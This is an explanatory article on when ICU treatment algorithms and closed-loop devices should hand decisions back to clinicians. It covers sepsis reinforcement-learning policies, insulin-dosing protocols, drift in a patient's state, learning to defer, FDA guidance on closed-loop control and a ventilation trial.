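# When an ICU treatment algorithm should hand over to a clinician as the patient changes

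## What does it mean for an ICU treatment algorithm to hand over to a clinician?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and its staff adjust treatment many times a day. Over the past decade, researchers have trained computer programs on old ICU records to recommend how much fluid or medication to give and which ventilator settings to use. A treatment algorithm can give good advice for hours, then give advice that no longer suits the patient. Handover, or deferral, is the point when the system stops deciding or recommending treatment and passes the decision to a clinician.

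### A patient with septic shock

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman has pneumonia. The infection has caused sepsis, a disordered response in which the body damages its own organs, and she is now in septic shock, meaning her blood pressure has fallen so low that her organs get too little blood. Clinicians raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Later, they may have to remove some of the fluid with diuretics, because too much also injures organs, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. Anthony Gordon, an intensive care specialist quoted in Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, says doctors still debate how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors.

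An algorithm guides her doses. At 08:00 her mean arterial pressure is 56 mmHg (clinicians usually aim for at least 65), and the algorithm recommends 600 mL of fluid over the next four hours with a low dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor. By noon the pressure is 67 and the recommendation drops to 150 mL. At 16:00 the pressure has fallen slightly, and the norepinephrine dose goes up. At 20:00 the pressure is down to 57, and the algorithm again recommends 600 mL. But her heart weakened during the afternoon and no longer pumps the extra fluid forward, so fluid is collecting in her lungs.

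Most of the patient's numbers at 20:00 are similar to those at 08:00, but her response to fluid has changed completely. A clinician should make the decision at 20:00, and arguably should have made the one at 16:00.

### State, action, reward, policy and value

Algorithms like hers come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from sequences of decisions and their eventual results. The *state* is the information the system has about the patient at the time of a decision, such as blood pressure, laboratory results, age and drugs already running. This information is always incomplete. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Medical world models* that clinical observations are partial measurements of the patient's condition. In the example, the algorithm has no information about the weakened heart unless somebody scans it and enters the result. Romero-Hernández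 and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, partly make up for missing information by giving their system the whole history of measurements and doses.

An *action* is a treatment choice for the next interval, here a pair of doses. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows. Many sepsis systems give no reward until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The choice of reward can greatly change what a system learns. When Romero-Hernández and Camara rewarded pain relief alone, patients whose clinicians had dosed more like the learned policy died somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.119). After they added a penalty for death, the correlation turned negative (−0.316). These correlations come from old records, so they don't show that either policy would cause or prevent deaths.

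A *policy* is a rule that maps the state to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments. The algorithm's policy is fixed once training ends. The clinicians' policy is whatever they tend to do in each state, and researchers usually estimate it from past records.

*Value* ties these together. It is the expected sum of future rewards from a given state under a given policy. Suppose that at noon 80 out of 100 patients like this woman would survive if the algorithm's policy chose every dose from then on. The value of that policy in that state is

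$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times (-100) = 60.$$

If only 70 would survive under the clinician's policy, that policy's value is 40, and the algorithm should continue. Most systems also discount later rewards slightly, often by 1% per step. A reward that arrives with the eighteenth four-hour decision, three days in, is then multiplied by $0.99^{17} \approx 0.84$, and the 60 becomes about 51. Value depends on both the policy and the patient's state, so the same policy may have a value of 60 at noon and 10 at 20:00 if the patient's state changes.

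### The AI Clinician

Most later work is modelled on the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 ICU admissions at one Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals across the United States. They took up to 72 hours of records from each admission, around the onset of sepsis, and divided them into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables. Within each step they averaged readings such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. They then used a clustering program to sort all the steps into 750 states.

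They divided fluid doses into five levels (none, plus four ranges of increasing dose) and vasopressor doses in the same way, which gives 25 possible actions. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, threw out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest value. This policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

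The model is memoryless, so its recommendation depends only on the patient's current state. The 48 variables include fluid already given, so the woman's state at 20:00 would probably not be exactly the same as at 08:00, but nothing in the state directly records how her blood pressure responded to that fluid. The four-hour step is also a limitation, because if she starts to deteriorate at 20:30, the next decision comes at midnight. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) traces the four-hour step in nearly all later sepsis studies back to this design, and cites a 2021 experiment in which one-hour steps changed the learned policy significantly.

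Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their policy in the test hospitals at 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The higher figure is hard to take literally, because it would mean that hardly anyone died in a group whose hospital mortality was 16.4%. With their discounting, survival after a full 72 hours of records has a value of only about 84 at the first decision (somewhat more for shorter records). They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. This association is hard to interpret because the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture, a problem that Zhao (2026) raises in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

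The team at Imperial College London has since shown the system's output to off-duty ICU doctors, using batches of real patient data. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's 2026 copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, still listed a bedside study in four ICUs as "not yet enrolling".

Systems from 2026 are more elaborate, but the evidence for them still comes from past records. In Pei, Bo and colleagues' *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes doses from a grid of 25 combinations every four hours, a second model picks the proposal with the best estimated value, and a clinician reviews the result. Romero-Hernández and Camara's system sets exact hourly doses of four types of sedative and painkiller. VentPilot, the subject of Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would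 make them a benefit?* (2026), recommends ventilator settings.

### Advice, control and what changes hands

All the systems above give recommendations, and a doctor decides whether to follow them. A closed-loop device instead measures the patient and adjusts a ventilator or a pump by itself. Aldo Faisal, one of the AI Clinician's developers, told IEEE Spectrum that in theory an AI could run the pumps that deliver fluids and drugs, but *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* says a human is expected to oversee it in practice. Zhao argues that a system should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are, so a pump controller would need much more than a system that only gives advice.

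In an advisory system, the clinician makes the decision throughout, so a handover changes the work needed to reach it. Before the handover, the clinician checks the system's recommendation, perhaps quickly on a busy night; afterwards, the clinician has to work out the treatment from the beginning. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* explains that checking can be hard because a system meant to improve on normal practice will sometimes recommend unusual doses, and the clinician has to tell the better ones from the harmful ones, perhaps without any explanation. A good handover signal would do part of this sorting for the clinician.

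The mildest form of handover is to withhold advice. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that does this, tried on the records of heart failure patients with kidney injury. It estimates a range for a treatment's effect on the individual patient and gives no recommendation if the range includes both benefit and harm. Withholding advice only works if somebody is looking and can tell a deliberate blank from a broken data feed. An alert is stronger because it calls the clinician to the decision, but it interrupts them each time.

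When a controlling system hands over, it gives up control, which can leave a gap before anyone takes over. If the program stops adjusting the norepinephrine, the pump must hold the last dose or drop to a preset one during that gap. An advisory system leaves no such gap, but the situation is much the same if a nurse keeps giving the last recommended dose while waiting for a doctor.

### One step or for good

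Handover can last for a single decision or for the rest of the stay, and the two can have very different values. We can illustrate this with the woman at 20:00, using hypothetical survival figures and ignoring discounting. If the algorithm carries on, 55 in 100 patients like her survive and the value is 10. If a clinician makes the 20:00 decision and the algorithm resumes at midnight, 60 survive and the value is 20. If the clinician keeps the case for the rest of her stay, 70 survive and the value is 40.

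The numbers are invented, but one would expect this pattern from a stale policy, meaning one still in use after the patient has changed so much that its choices are no longer good. One good decision at 20:00 helps a little, but at midnight the algorithm resumes control and makes the same error about her heart. If the problem had been temporary, such as a faulty pressure sensor that a nurse replaces within the hour, a one-step handover would have captured nearly all the benefit and left the clinician free afterwards.

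Hospitals also use "handover" or "handoff" for the change of shift, when one doctor or nurse briefs the next. That handover happens at a scheduled time, and the person leaving can explain what they have been trying to do and what worries them. An algorithm can hand over at any decision point, may do so when the doctor is busy with another patient, and provides no briefing unless its designers have built one in.

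### Learning to defer, once and repeatedly

Machine learning has a literature on when a model should give way to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, which they called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their idea was to bring the human expert's decisions into the quantity that the model minimises in training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this on a firmer footing. They train a classifier $h$, which makes predictions, together with a rejector $r$, which decides who answers. For a case $x$ with true answer $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the loss of the whole team is

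$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

The team's loss counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. This loss is hard to minimise directly because the rejector's output jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth substitute that leads to the same best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

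Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays is wrong on 20% of images of a certain kind, while the radiologist is wrong on 10%. The program should defer to the radiologist on these images. If using the radiologist's time carries a penalty $c$, on the same scale as the errors, the program should defer only if $0.10 + c < 0.20$. So it defers at $c = 0.05$ and keeps the case at $c = 0.15$. The program's own uncertainty is not enough to decide whether to defer. If the radiologist were also wrong on 20% of these images, deferring would not reduce errors, however unsure the program was. A rule like Gutman and colleagues', which considers only uncertainty about the treatment, leaves out this comparison.

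The X-ray program decides once per image whether to hand over, and its decision doesn't affect the next image. In the ICU, the dose at 16:00 helps determine the patient's state at 20:00, and a system that keeps the decision at 16:00 can still hand over at 20:00. So even if the clinician would do better, the system has to compare handing over now with waiting one more step and choosing again.

Waiting too long to hand over can cause irreversible harm. If the algorithm keeps the 20:00 decision, the woman receives another 600 mL. A clinician who arrives at midnight can remove fluid with diuretics over some hours, but cannot undo a cardiac arrest or revive kidney tissue that has died from lack of blood. An equally skilled clinician would start with the patient in a worse state at midnight than at 20:00, which is the case for handing over before harm is visible.

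Handing over too soon also has drawbacks. In a twelve-bed unit, an algorithm that makes a decision for each patient every four hours makes 72 decisions a day. If it hands over one in four, the doctors get 18 extra calls a day, and an hourly algorithm would produce 72 calls at the same rate. Zhao notes that alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding properly because there are too many alerts, can cause harm even when the model is accurate. Where the algorithm's policy is still the better one, as in the noon example, a handover loses value as well as taking up the doctor's time. Sequential Learning-to-Defer is a method for handling this trade-off, but researchers have tested it only on a toy problem, a diabetes simulator, and HIV records, not on ICU patients.

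## How does a treatment policy go out of date during one patient's stay?

The woman's algorithm was the same at 20:00 as at 08:00, but her heart had weakened in between. This is an example of patient-state drift, in which a patient's condition or response to treatment changes during one stay and becomes less like the cases the policy learned from. Her case combined two problems: fluid now affected her differently, and nobody had measured her heart function. Patients can also drift into conditions that the training records hardly cover, sometimes because of the policy's own earlier decisions.

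### States that are rare in the records

A policy's advice is based on how similar patients fared, so it is least reliable where there were few of them. Suppose a man with sepsis starts bleeding from a stomach ulcer on his third day. His blood pressure falls, his heart speeds up and his haemoglobin drops. A system modelled on the AI Clinician must assign him to the closest of its 750 states. That state probably consists mostly of patients whose pressure was low because of infection, so the system recommends fluid and norepinephrine. He needs blood and somebody to stop the bleeding, but neither is among the system's 25 actions.

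An out-of-date policy's recommendation can still look reasonable. Many newer systems rule out treatments that clinicians rarely gave in similar states, but this check is reliable only if those states closely resemble the patient's. The policies in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, for example, depend on a program that uses the most similar recorded steps to estimate what clinicians would do. The program finds such steps for every patient, even when the best matches are not very similar.

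Insulin dosing shows the same problem in real data. Insulin sensitivity is how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers blood glucose. Very high sensitivity is uncommon, but it is when a dose is most likely to cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level. In *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019) built a forecasting model from 681 episodes of ICU treatment and had the least data in this range. Putting the values on a logarithmic scale made the estimates there less patchy, but they still relied on the same limited data.

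### The same dose, a different effect

A patient's response to treatment can also change while their measurements look ordinary. The best-measured example is again insulin sensitivity. *Variability of insulin sensitivity during the first 4 days of critical illness* (Pretty, Le Compte and colleagues, 2012) covers 164 patients at Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand who had all started a glucose protocol within 12 hours of reaching the ICU. Nurses measured glucose every hour or two, and the researchers later fitted a model of glucose and insulin to the records to estimate each patient's insulin sensitivity every hour. They then compared successive blocks of time on the protocol.

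| Blocks compared | Change in median sensitivity | Patients whose sensitivity rose |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 and 6–12 | +42% | 74% |
| Hours 6–12 and 12–18 | +28% | 76% |
| Hours 12–18 and 18–24 | +1% | 55% |
| Hours 18–24 and 24–48 | +9% | 58% |

The first two increases multiply to $1.42 \times 1.28 \approx 1.82$, so the median was about 82% higher after 12 to 18 hours than at the start. Suppose a dose first lowers a patient's glucose from 8.0 to 6.0 mmol/L. If the drop grows in proportion to sensitivity and all else is equal, the same dose would later lower glucose from 8.0 to about 4.4 mmol/L, a drop of 3.6. A policy that based doses on the glucose level alone would give the same dose in both situations.

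Pretty and colleagues think insulin sensitivity probably rises because stress hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline, which surge at the start of a critical illness, decline over the next 12 to 48 hours. They explain that glucose barely responds to insulin early on, so many protocols keep raising the dose, and a lot of insulin can already be in the blood when sensitivity recovers. Sensitivity is also least predictable in the early hours, and the spread of its hour-to-hour changes shrank by 40% between the first block of time and the second. Sensitivity here is a fitted value that also absorbs measurement error and changes in the liver's glucose output, although it agreed closely with the standard laboratory test in a separate study of people outside intensive care.

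Some protocols estimate the patient's changing response instead of assuming a fixed one. STAR (Stochastic TARgeted), which nurses run on a tablet computer, re-estimates the patient's sensitivity to insulin from each new glucose measurement. *Risk and reward* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) describes how STAR then forecasts a range for that sensitivity over the next one to three hours, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the values that followed in earlier patients with the same starting sensitivity. STAR uses this range to predict a range of glucose levels for each combination of insulin and feeding, and allows only combinations with at most a 5% risk of glucose below 4.4 mmol/L. Because the range depends on how far ahead the forecast goes, a treatment may be safe for one hour but not for three, in which case the nurse has to measure again after an hour.

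The 2019 model bases its forecast on the last two sensitivity values instead of one. In tests on patients whose data were not used to build the model, about 90% of the next values fell inside the predicted range, as intended. The range was narrower than the older model's in about 70% of hours, but typically wider when sensitivity had just changed by more than 20%, because patients who have been changing tend to keep changing. About one value in ten still falls outside the range, and STAR cannot correct for it until the next measurement.

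STAR has been used at the bedside for years, unlike most of the systems discussed so far. *Safety, efficacy and clinical generalization of the STAR protocol* (Stewart, Pretty and colleagues, 2016) analyses the records of 267 patients in Christchurch and 47 in Gyula, Hungary. The two ICUs fed patients and gave insulin differently, and the Hungarian patients were much sicker. In both ICUs, glucose was between 4.4 and 8.0 mmol/L for about 87% of the time in the typical treatment episode. Severe hypoglycaemia (below 2.2 mmol/L) occurred in four patients in Christchurch and two in Gyula. These results support the claim that STAR keeps glucose in range as patients change, but without a randomised comparison group they can't show that patients did better because of it.

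There is less evidence on policies learned from patient records. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, tested common learning algorithms in simulators of four treatment tasks, with noise, varying drug responses and missing measurements. The algorithms performed inconsistently.

### Measurements that lag behind the patient

Under STAR's one-to-three-hour limit, nurses measure each patient's glucose 11 to 12 times a day. In the 2020 virtual trials, Uyttendaele and colleagues tested less frequent measurement by raising the longest permitted gap from three hours to six. They gave each virtual patient the hourly insulin sensitivity of a real one. Measurements fell from 12 a day to 8, and the number of treatment episodes with severe hypoglycaemia rose from 14 to 19 out of 681. However, there were only 12 such episodes at a four-hour limit, and differences this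 small may be noise.

One virtual patient became more sensitive to insulin at hour 12. With a three-hour limit between measurements, STAR detected the change and adjusted the treatment at hour 15. With a six-hour limit, it had no new measurement at hour 15, and by hour 18 the patient was severely hypoglycaemic. The policy was the same in both runs and would have chosen a suitable dose at hour 15 if it had been given a new measurement.

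Ordinary ICU practice is closer to the longer gaps. In the French ICUs covered by *Beyond blood glucose targets*, staff measured glucose at least every four hours in 550 of 649 patients. Laboratory tests and heart scans are usually even further apart. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) point out in *medDreamer* that the gaps also carry information, because clinicians decide whom to test partly by how worried they are. A program that fills a gap with an average loses this information, whereas their system takes as an input how long ago each variable was last measured.

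Fixed time steps add a further delay. A common design averages the measurements from one window and uses them to choose the treatment for the next. With four-hour windows, the treatment given just before midnight is based on measurements from 16:00 to 20:00, which are by then four to eight hours old. Averaging can also hide a trend. If a patient's blood pressure falls steadily from 76 to 52 mmHg over those four hours, the average is 64 mmHg, almost exactly the usual target.

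### Treatment that leads somewhere new

Suppose doctors follow the AI Clinician's policy, with its lower fluid and higher vasopressor doses. After one step, the patient is probably still in a state that the records cover well. After two days, the patient may be on a high dose of norepinephrine with very little fluid given. Few doctors would have allowed that combination to develop, so there are few records of what works next. The policy's estimates are least reliable here and its next choice is more likely to be wrong, which can take the patient even further from anything in the data. A policy that imitated clinicians perfectly would mostly avoid this problem but would offer them little new guidance.

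The more decisions a policy makes, the more likely it is to take the patient into a state unfamiliar to it. If each decision carries a 1% chance of this, twelve in a row carry $1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$. This estimate is a bit pessimistic, since a policy that decides more often can also correct itself sooner. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained models on data that presented a two-hour insulin infusion as twelve separate ten-minute decisions. These models did worse than expected, even in a simulator that let them decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues offer compounding errors as a likely explanation but did not test it separately.

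### The temporal resampling trial

That result comes from a simulated trial of how regular time steps affect a policy. Clinicians act at irregular times, but researchers usually rearrange the records into equal steps before training, which is called temporal resampling. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed had used resampled data, and that only three had tested a policy on people in a prospective trial.

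The first analysis used real records from 12,238 ICU patients on insulin infusions at a Boston hospital. It covered the times when staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading or cut it after a low one. Staff typically took 14 minutes to react to a high reading and 8 to react to a low one, so the reading and the reaction usually fall into the same time step. The resampled data then pair the reaction with readings from the step before, so the high glucose that prompted the extra insulin appears to come after it, as if the insulin had caused it. This happened to over 70% of the pairs, and more often with longer steps. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose entirely.

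For the trial, Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They trained the policies on 18 of the patients, tuned them on six and tested them on the other six, in runs of up to 48 simulated hours. A separate program played the clinician, making competent but imperfect decisions at random intervals of 10 to 120 minutes. They prepared its records in four ways: unprocessed, with the original timing; split into ten-minute decisions; averaged over two hours; and averaged over four hours. They trained three learning algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

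Two of the algorithms are designed to improve on the simulated clinician they learn from, and both clearly did when trained on unprocessed data. Results were worse with two-hour data than with ten-minute data, and worse still with four-hour data. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and the gap between these policies and those trained on unprocessed data reached 60%.

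The score reflects safety fairly directly. It rewards time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L and heavily penalises runs that end early because glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3, levels that would be an emergency in any real patient. The third algorithm copies the clinician, and nearly all its runs ended early when it was trained on averaged data. For the other two, early endings tended to be most common after training on averaged data and least common after training on the ten-minute data. Only training on unprocessed data consistently both increased time in range and reduced early endings.

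Off-policy evaluation, the usual check using past records, did not catch the problem. Frost and colleagues used a form called fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second model predicts from the records how much reward a policy would earn. The model predicted that policies trained on averaged data would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the clinician, but in the simulator they at best matched the clinician. The second model had been trained on the same distorted records as the policies. With unprocessed data, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

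The trial undermines two assumptions behind sepsis policies that decide every four hours: that four-hour averages preserve cause and effect, and that a good score on four-hour records is evidence of safety. It changed the time step of the training data, then tested the policies on decisions 10 to 120 minutes apart or, in a second version, every 10 minutes. No policy ran on a four-hour schedule, so the trial doesn't measure the harm of deciding that rarely. How far the results apply to sepsis patients is uncertain, because the simulated patients had diabetes and were not critically ill, the simulator tracks very few measurements, and the decisions were timed at random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse.

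The effect of step size looks smaller in the comparison on ICU records. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compares policies learned with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. In the more stable of its two set-ups, the policies' estimated values on four-hour test data were between 94.4 and 94.9, against 94.1 for the clinicians (100 would mean that everyone survived). The uncertainty around each estimate was several times larger than these differences. One-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, by a small margin. But all of these estimates come from resampled records, and one of the two evaluation methods used was fitted Q-evaluation, which Frost and colleagues found far too optimistic on such data. The small differences are therefore weak reassurance about four-hour steps.

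### Right on average, wrong for a phase

Better timing would not help if a policy treats two phases of an illness as the same state. Suppose that patients with a certain set of readings are sometimes in an early phase of septic shock, when fluid helps, and sometimes in a late phase, when it does harm. With hypothetical figures, survival per 100 patients is:

| | Give fluid | Withhold fluid |
|---|---|---|
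| Early phase | 80 | 60 |
| Late phase | 60 | 70 |

If 70% of the recorded steps with these readings are from the early phase, average survival is $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 74$ with fluid and $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 70 = 63$ without it. The policy therefore learns to give fluid, which is the better choice on average. In the late phase, though, giving fluid leads to 10 more deaths in every 100 patients. Because the readings don't show which phase the patient is in, the policy makes the same choice at every step for as long as the late phase lasts.

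More records of the same kind would not change this. If $p$ is the share of early steps, fluid comes out ahead whenever

$$80p + 60(1-p) > 60p + 70(1-p),$$

that is, whenever $p$ is more than one third. The overall score hides the problem too. A policy that could tell the phases apart would reach $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 70 = 77$, only three points more than the policy that always gives fluid.

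STAR once had a milder version of this problem. It used one forecasting model for the whole stay, although insulin sensitivity is lower and less predictable in the first 18 hours. In *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes*, Thomas, Pretty and colleagues (2014) built a separate model for those hours. The general model was almost indistinguishable from one for the later hours alone, unsurprisingly, since the first 18 hours made up only about 14% of the data. In virtual trials on 287 patients, the separate model cut the share of early glucose values below 4.4 mmol/L from 5.5% to 4.4%. This probably overstates the benefit, because they built and tested the model on the same patients. Part of the reduction also came from more cautious dosing, with median glucose slightly higher.

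A switch at 18 hours works because the stress hormones fall on a roughly predictable schedule, but it doesn't suit everyone. In Pretty and colleagues' data, 22% of patients were no more sensitive to insulin after 12 to 18 hours than at the start. The woman's heart failure followed no schedule, so a policy that accounted for the time since admission would still have given her the fluid at 20:00.

### Slower change across the hospital

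A policy can also go out of date over months or years as the hospital changes around it, which is called population drift. For example, after a 2001 trial reported lower mortality with glucose at or below 6.1 mmol/L, doctors had reason to give insulin generously. *Critical care nutrition and the legacy of Rinaldo Bellomo* describes how a later trial, NICE-SUGAR, found higher mortality with a target of 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L than with 6 to 10 mmol/L. In the recent French data, 449 of the 649 patients had an upper limit above 10 mmol/L. A policy trained on records from an ICU with the old target might give insulin at 8 mmol/L, a level most doctors would now leave untreated.

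The remedy is to retrain the policy on newer records, with a reward that reflects the new target. Retraining also works when a policy is used for a different group of patients. In the first pilot trial of STAR in Liège, patients who had just had heart surgery varied more in insulin sensitivity than the forecasting model predicted. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* used a version of the model rebuilt with data from heart surgery patients and from the first days of stay.

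If the policy's glucose target is out of date, handing over to a clinician can protect one patient but doesn't correct the target. The next patient gets the same advice from the first hour, and a system that hands over every time is no longer useful. Retraining is poorly suited to drift within a stay. A hospital could add heart scans to the records and train a new version of the woman's algorithm, which might well advise next year's patients better, but the decision about her fluid at 20:00 still has to come from the old version or a clinician.

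## How do bedside devices that already control treatment hand it back?

When the woman's algorithm stops being useful, a doctor is still making each decision, but a closed-loop device controls the treatment itself, so somebody has to take control back. ICUs already use closed-loop ventilators, and their makers have had to decide when the device should give up control, what happens to the treatment meanwhile, and what the clinician needs to know. They have worked out in detail what should happen when a sensor or pump breaks, but much less about what should happen when a working algorithm no longer suits the patient.

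### Sensor, algorithm and actuator

In a closed-loop device, a sensor measures something about the patient, a control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a change in treatment, and an actuator, such as a pump, makes that change. The patient's response shows up in the next measurement, which closes the loop. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden, 2022) tested a system that used a catheter in an artery as the sensor, an algorithm running on a laptop, and a syringe pump filled with norepinephrine as the actuator.

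A closed-loop device measures within seconds or minutes whether it is reaching its target, while a sepsis policy whose only reward is survival has no such check during the stay. A handover rule is therefore easier to write for the device, which can return control to the clinician when it can't hold the target. But the patient can get worse even while the device holds its target, because the target is only one measurement.

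### Entering and leaving automatic control

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), is not legally binding. Much of it builds on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment.

The FDA's guidance defines entrance criteria as the information a device needs about the patient, itself and its surroundings before it starts automatic control. It defines exit criteria as the information the device gives the user when automatic control is ending, but elsewhere it also uses the term for the conditions under which a device switches modes.

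A device enters fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In the FDA's example, a drug pump whose sensor comes loose alerts the user and continues at a preset dose. Its screen should show how much drug it gave automatically, the recent vital signs, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the user should enter any drug they gave by hand. Otherwise the device would underestimate the total dose and might exceed its safety limit.

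A preset dose is not always the safest fallback. Stopping a norepinephrine pump could let the patient's blood pressure collapse, because the drug wears off within minutes, but an insulin pump that kept running while glucose was falling could cause severe hypoglycaemia. The FDA lets the manufacturer choose the fallback mode, but recommends that it never interfere with a user trying to take over. It also wants manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need.

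Some protections apply whether or not anything has failed. The FDA suggests limits on the dose, the total given over time and how fast the dose can change. For example, an anaesthesia machine should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, roughly the level in room air. A limit on total fluid might have stopped the woman's second 600 mL, but it would also stop fluid for a patient who needed it.

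### When the clinician only supervises

A nurse who watches a device adjust a norepinephrine pump may know less about how the patient has been responding than one who adjusts it by hand every ten minutes. The FDA calls this loss of situational awareness, meaning that the user knows less about the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. It also warns of complacency, in which users check less often because they trust the device, and of fading skills among staff who rarely make the decisions themselves.

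Mode confusion occurs when a clinician is mistaken about which mode a device is in. Some devices switch between several algorithms, such as one for low blood oxygen and another for normal levels. A nurse may also believe a pump is still adjusting the dose when it has already fallen back to a fixed one. To prevent such mistakes, the FDA recommends that the device always display its current mode, notify users of every switch and show the reason for it.

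These errors are hard to predict before people use a device in real conditions, so the FDA recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and the device falls back. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a developing danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience failed automation and missed alerts in practice sessions.

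### A fault or a poor fit

Under the FDA's definition, a detected fault triggers the fallback mode, but the algorithm treating the woman had no fault at 20:00. Handing over early would have required a forecast that she would do worse if the algorithm continued treating her.

The FDA guidance acknowledges that some changes in the patient, as well as device failures, can prevent a device from delivering treatment as intended. It recommends a warning when the device is nearing its safe operating limits or can't control its target, such as when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. A device with these warnings would alert clinicians in some cases when the patient's state drifts, but usually only once it has difficulty controlling the one variable it measures.

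The FDA mostly expects manufacturers to deal in advance with drift in a patient's response to treatment. It lists disease progression, changing sensitivity to a drug and daily rhythms as reasons the response may drift. Manufacturers should work out how much the response can vary, including in the worst cases, and show that the algorithm works across that range. They can do some of this testing on simulated patients if they have evidence that the simulation is realistic. The label should describe the conditions they tested, including how long the device ran.

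This approach suits a device that controls blood pressure with one drug, because researchers can measure how much the response to that drug varies. It would be much harder to apply to a policy that chooses fluid and vasopressor doses for three days, during which infection, bleeding and heart failure can each change their effects. The FDA also notes that if a study adjusted an infusion once an hour and a device applies the same rules more often, the manufacturer should consider how the more frequent adjustments affect safety.

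The FDA's guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of such algorithms with the agency. It also asks them to describe the model and how they trained it, and to explain how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. The guidance sets no test for when a learned policy should hand over to a clinician, so each manufacturer would have to propose its own.

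### Automated ventilation in the ACTiVE trial

ACTiVE, published in JAMA as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), was the first large randomised trial to compare closed-loop with conventional ventilation. Seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation, if staff expected them to need it for at least a day. Half were assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators.

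To start this mode, staff enter the patient's sex and height and choose target ranges for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. The ventilator then adjusts breathing support, oxygen and pressure by itself, and can reduce support as the patient recovers. According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the trial, the ventilator restores the previous level of support if the patient stops breathing or blood oxygen falls during this reduction. This safeguard responds to a change in the patient but leaves the device in control.

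Staff can also select presets for particular conditions. The usual oxygen saturation target is 92–96%, but it is 88–94% for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. If a patient with pneumonia develops ARDS, a clinician has to recognise the change and choose the new preset. Until then, the loop can work correctly but with an out-of-date target.

| | Closed-loop | Conventional |
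|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 602 | 599 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe shortage of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Ventilator-free days are days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, and a patient who dies counts as zero. Neither this measure nor deaths differed convincingly between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of death ran from 14% lower to 25% higher with the closed loop, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The differences in oxygen shortage and rescue treatment favoured the closed loop, but they were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes compared.

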